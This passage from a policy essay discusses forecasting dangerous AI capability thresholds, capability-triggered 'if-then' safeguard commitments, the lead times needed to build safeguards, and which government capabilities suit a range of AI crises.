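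Publishing the weight given to each threshold lets readers substitute their own. Moving 15 percentage points of weight from the lowest threshold to the highest cuts the chance of a crossing within a year from 21% to 11%. Readers who disagree about the threshold can then see that they may still agree about the trend.

The August forecasts from the AI Futures Project are a good example of this openness, although they weight methods instead of thresholds. The forecasters published their weights and separated the model's results from their own judgment. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

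### Plans triggered by capability

A plan for a dangerous AI capability does not have to predict when it will arrive. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticise governments for predicting the likeliest threats and preparing for those. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues think developers can partly avoid this problem with "if-then commitments", in which they name a capability in advance and promise specific safeguards if tests find it.

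Such a plan requires forecasting the pace only over the time it takes to build the safeguard. If the pace is uncertain by 24%, the standard error is 1.4 months over a six-month project and 8.6 months over a three-year wait. The developer still needs a safety margin to cover the uncertainty about the threshold.

Suppose the best guess for the dangerous level is a horizon of one work-month, with a tenfold interval, and a safeguard takes six months to build. To be 90% sure of finishing in time on a steady trend, the developer must start 10.7 months before the best-guess crossing, when the horizon is about 21 hours. With a hundredfold interval, the developer must start when the horizon is about 9 hours. If the reported 40-hour horizon is right, the leading systems have passed both starting points, so the developer would have to start at once.

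Faster preparation allows a later trigger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's preference for "anytime" measures, which a developer can add quickly to existing systems. If the safeguard above took one month, the trigger could rise to 56 hours. Shah and colleagues also warn that less predictable progress requires wider margins, which eventually become too expensive. They expect capability to rise fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. Developers would therefore do better to schedule tests by growth in those inputs than to run them every quarter.

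The main objection is that people who disagree about a threshold will also disagree about whether to act. Mengesha and colleagues note that uncertainty about a threshold can block cooperation in climate negotiations. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capabilities and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A common threshold would have covered both models, though Anterola and colleagues note that no authority can yet enforce one.

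Governments can avoid part of this dispute by preparing measures that are useful wherever the threshold lies. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a range of AI crises and ranked them under several strategies. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most strategies. But when they counted only measures that would decisively stop a crisis, containing a deployed AI system came first and mobilising institutions fell far behind. No capability received more than two ratings, so the rankings are tentative.
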